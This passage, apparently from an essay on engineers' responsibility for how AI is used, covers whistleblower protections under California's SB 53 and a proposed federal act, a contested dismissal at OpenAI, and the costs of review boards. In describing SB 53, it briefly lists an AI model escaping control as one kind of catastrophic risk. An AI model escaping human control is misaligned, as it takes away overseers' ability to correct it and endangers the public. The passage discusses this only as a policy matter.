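Staff whose company ignores their concerns may have to tell someone outside it. Protected reporting helps at step 4, and only for people who have already noticed a harm. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Most protections cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many uses of AI that worry engineers are legal.

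California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further for frontier AI developers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law. Only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and brief the board every quarter.

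SB 53 has gaps. Late amendments removed contractors from its whistleblower protection, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million, but an employee can also sue for damages. More important for the question of use, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It would therefore give little help to a Google engineer worried about a lawful Pentagon operation, or to the tracking engineer.

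In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to broaden protection, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. The National Whistleblower Center says that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and that no employment contract could waive these rights. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of late August, neither the bill nor the amendment had become law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill might leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

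Even under a good law against retaliation, someone has to prove why an employee was dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely prove retaliation in such cases, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

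### What asking costs

Some of these measures take little time. Sticky stories took participants about eight minutes longer than plain ones, so giving them to a thousand developers would add roughly 140 hours of work. Review takes much longer. If a laboratory starts 200 small experiments a year and each waits ten working days for approval, the waits add up to 2,000 days, and researchers will probably stop proposing unusual experiments. A frontier lab that believes its rivals are careless will also see every delay as a danger.

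Asking about use can start political arguments at work that staff can't easily avoid. One engineer in the survey kept quiet partly because such discussions "can lead to a hostile work environment". Colleagues who disagree about Gaza or Ukraine won't settle it in a product meeting. A right to refuse work also has to cover people who object to causes their colleagues support. A company can limit these arguments by publishing which uses it will refuse, so that staff occasionally debate the rule instead of debating every customer.

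The hardest drawback of review to measure is the loss of research it prevents. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory, and he thought no one would for many years. Number theory now underlies much of the encryption that protects bank payments, private messages and military communications. A review board in 1940 could not have predicted any of these uses. If it had required researchers to say how their work would be used before approving it, it would have learned nothing and might have prevented the mathematics from being developed.

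This is a good reason to leave early research alone and ask the questions when a company builds a product or signs a contract. But the questions can also come too late, as they did at Los Alamos. A company that sells tracking software can predict much more easily than Hardy could that somebody will want to follow people against their will, so it can ask about that in the first month.
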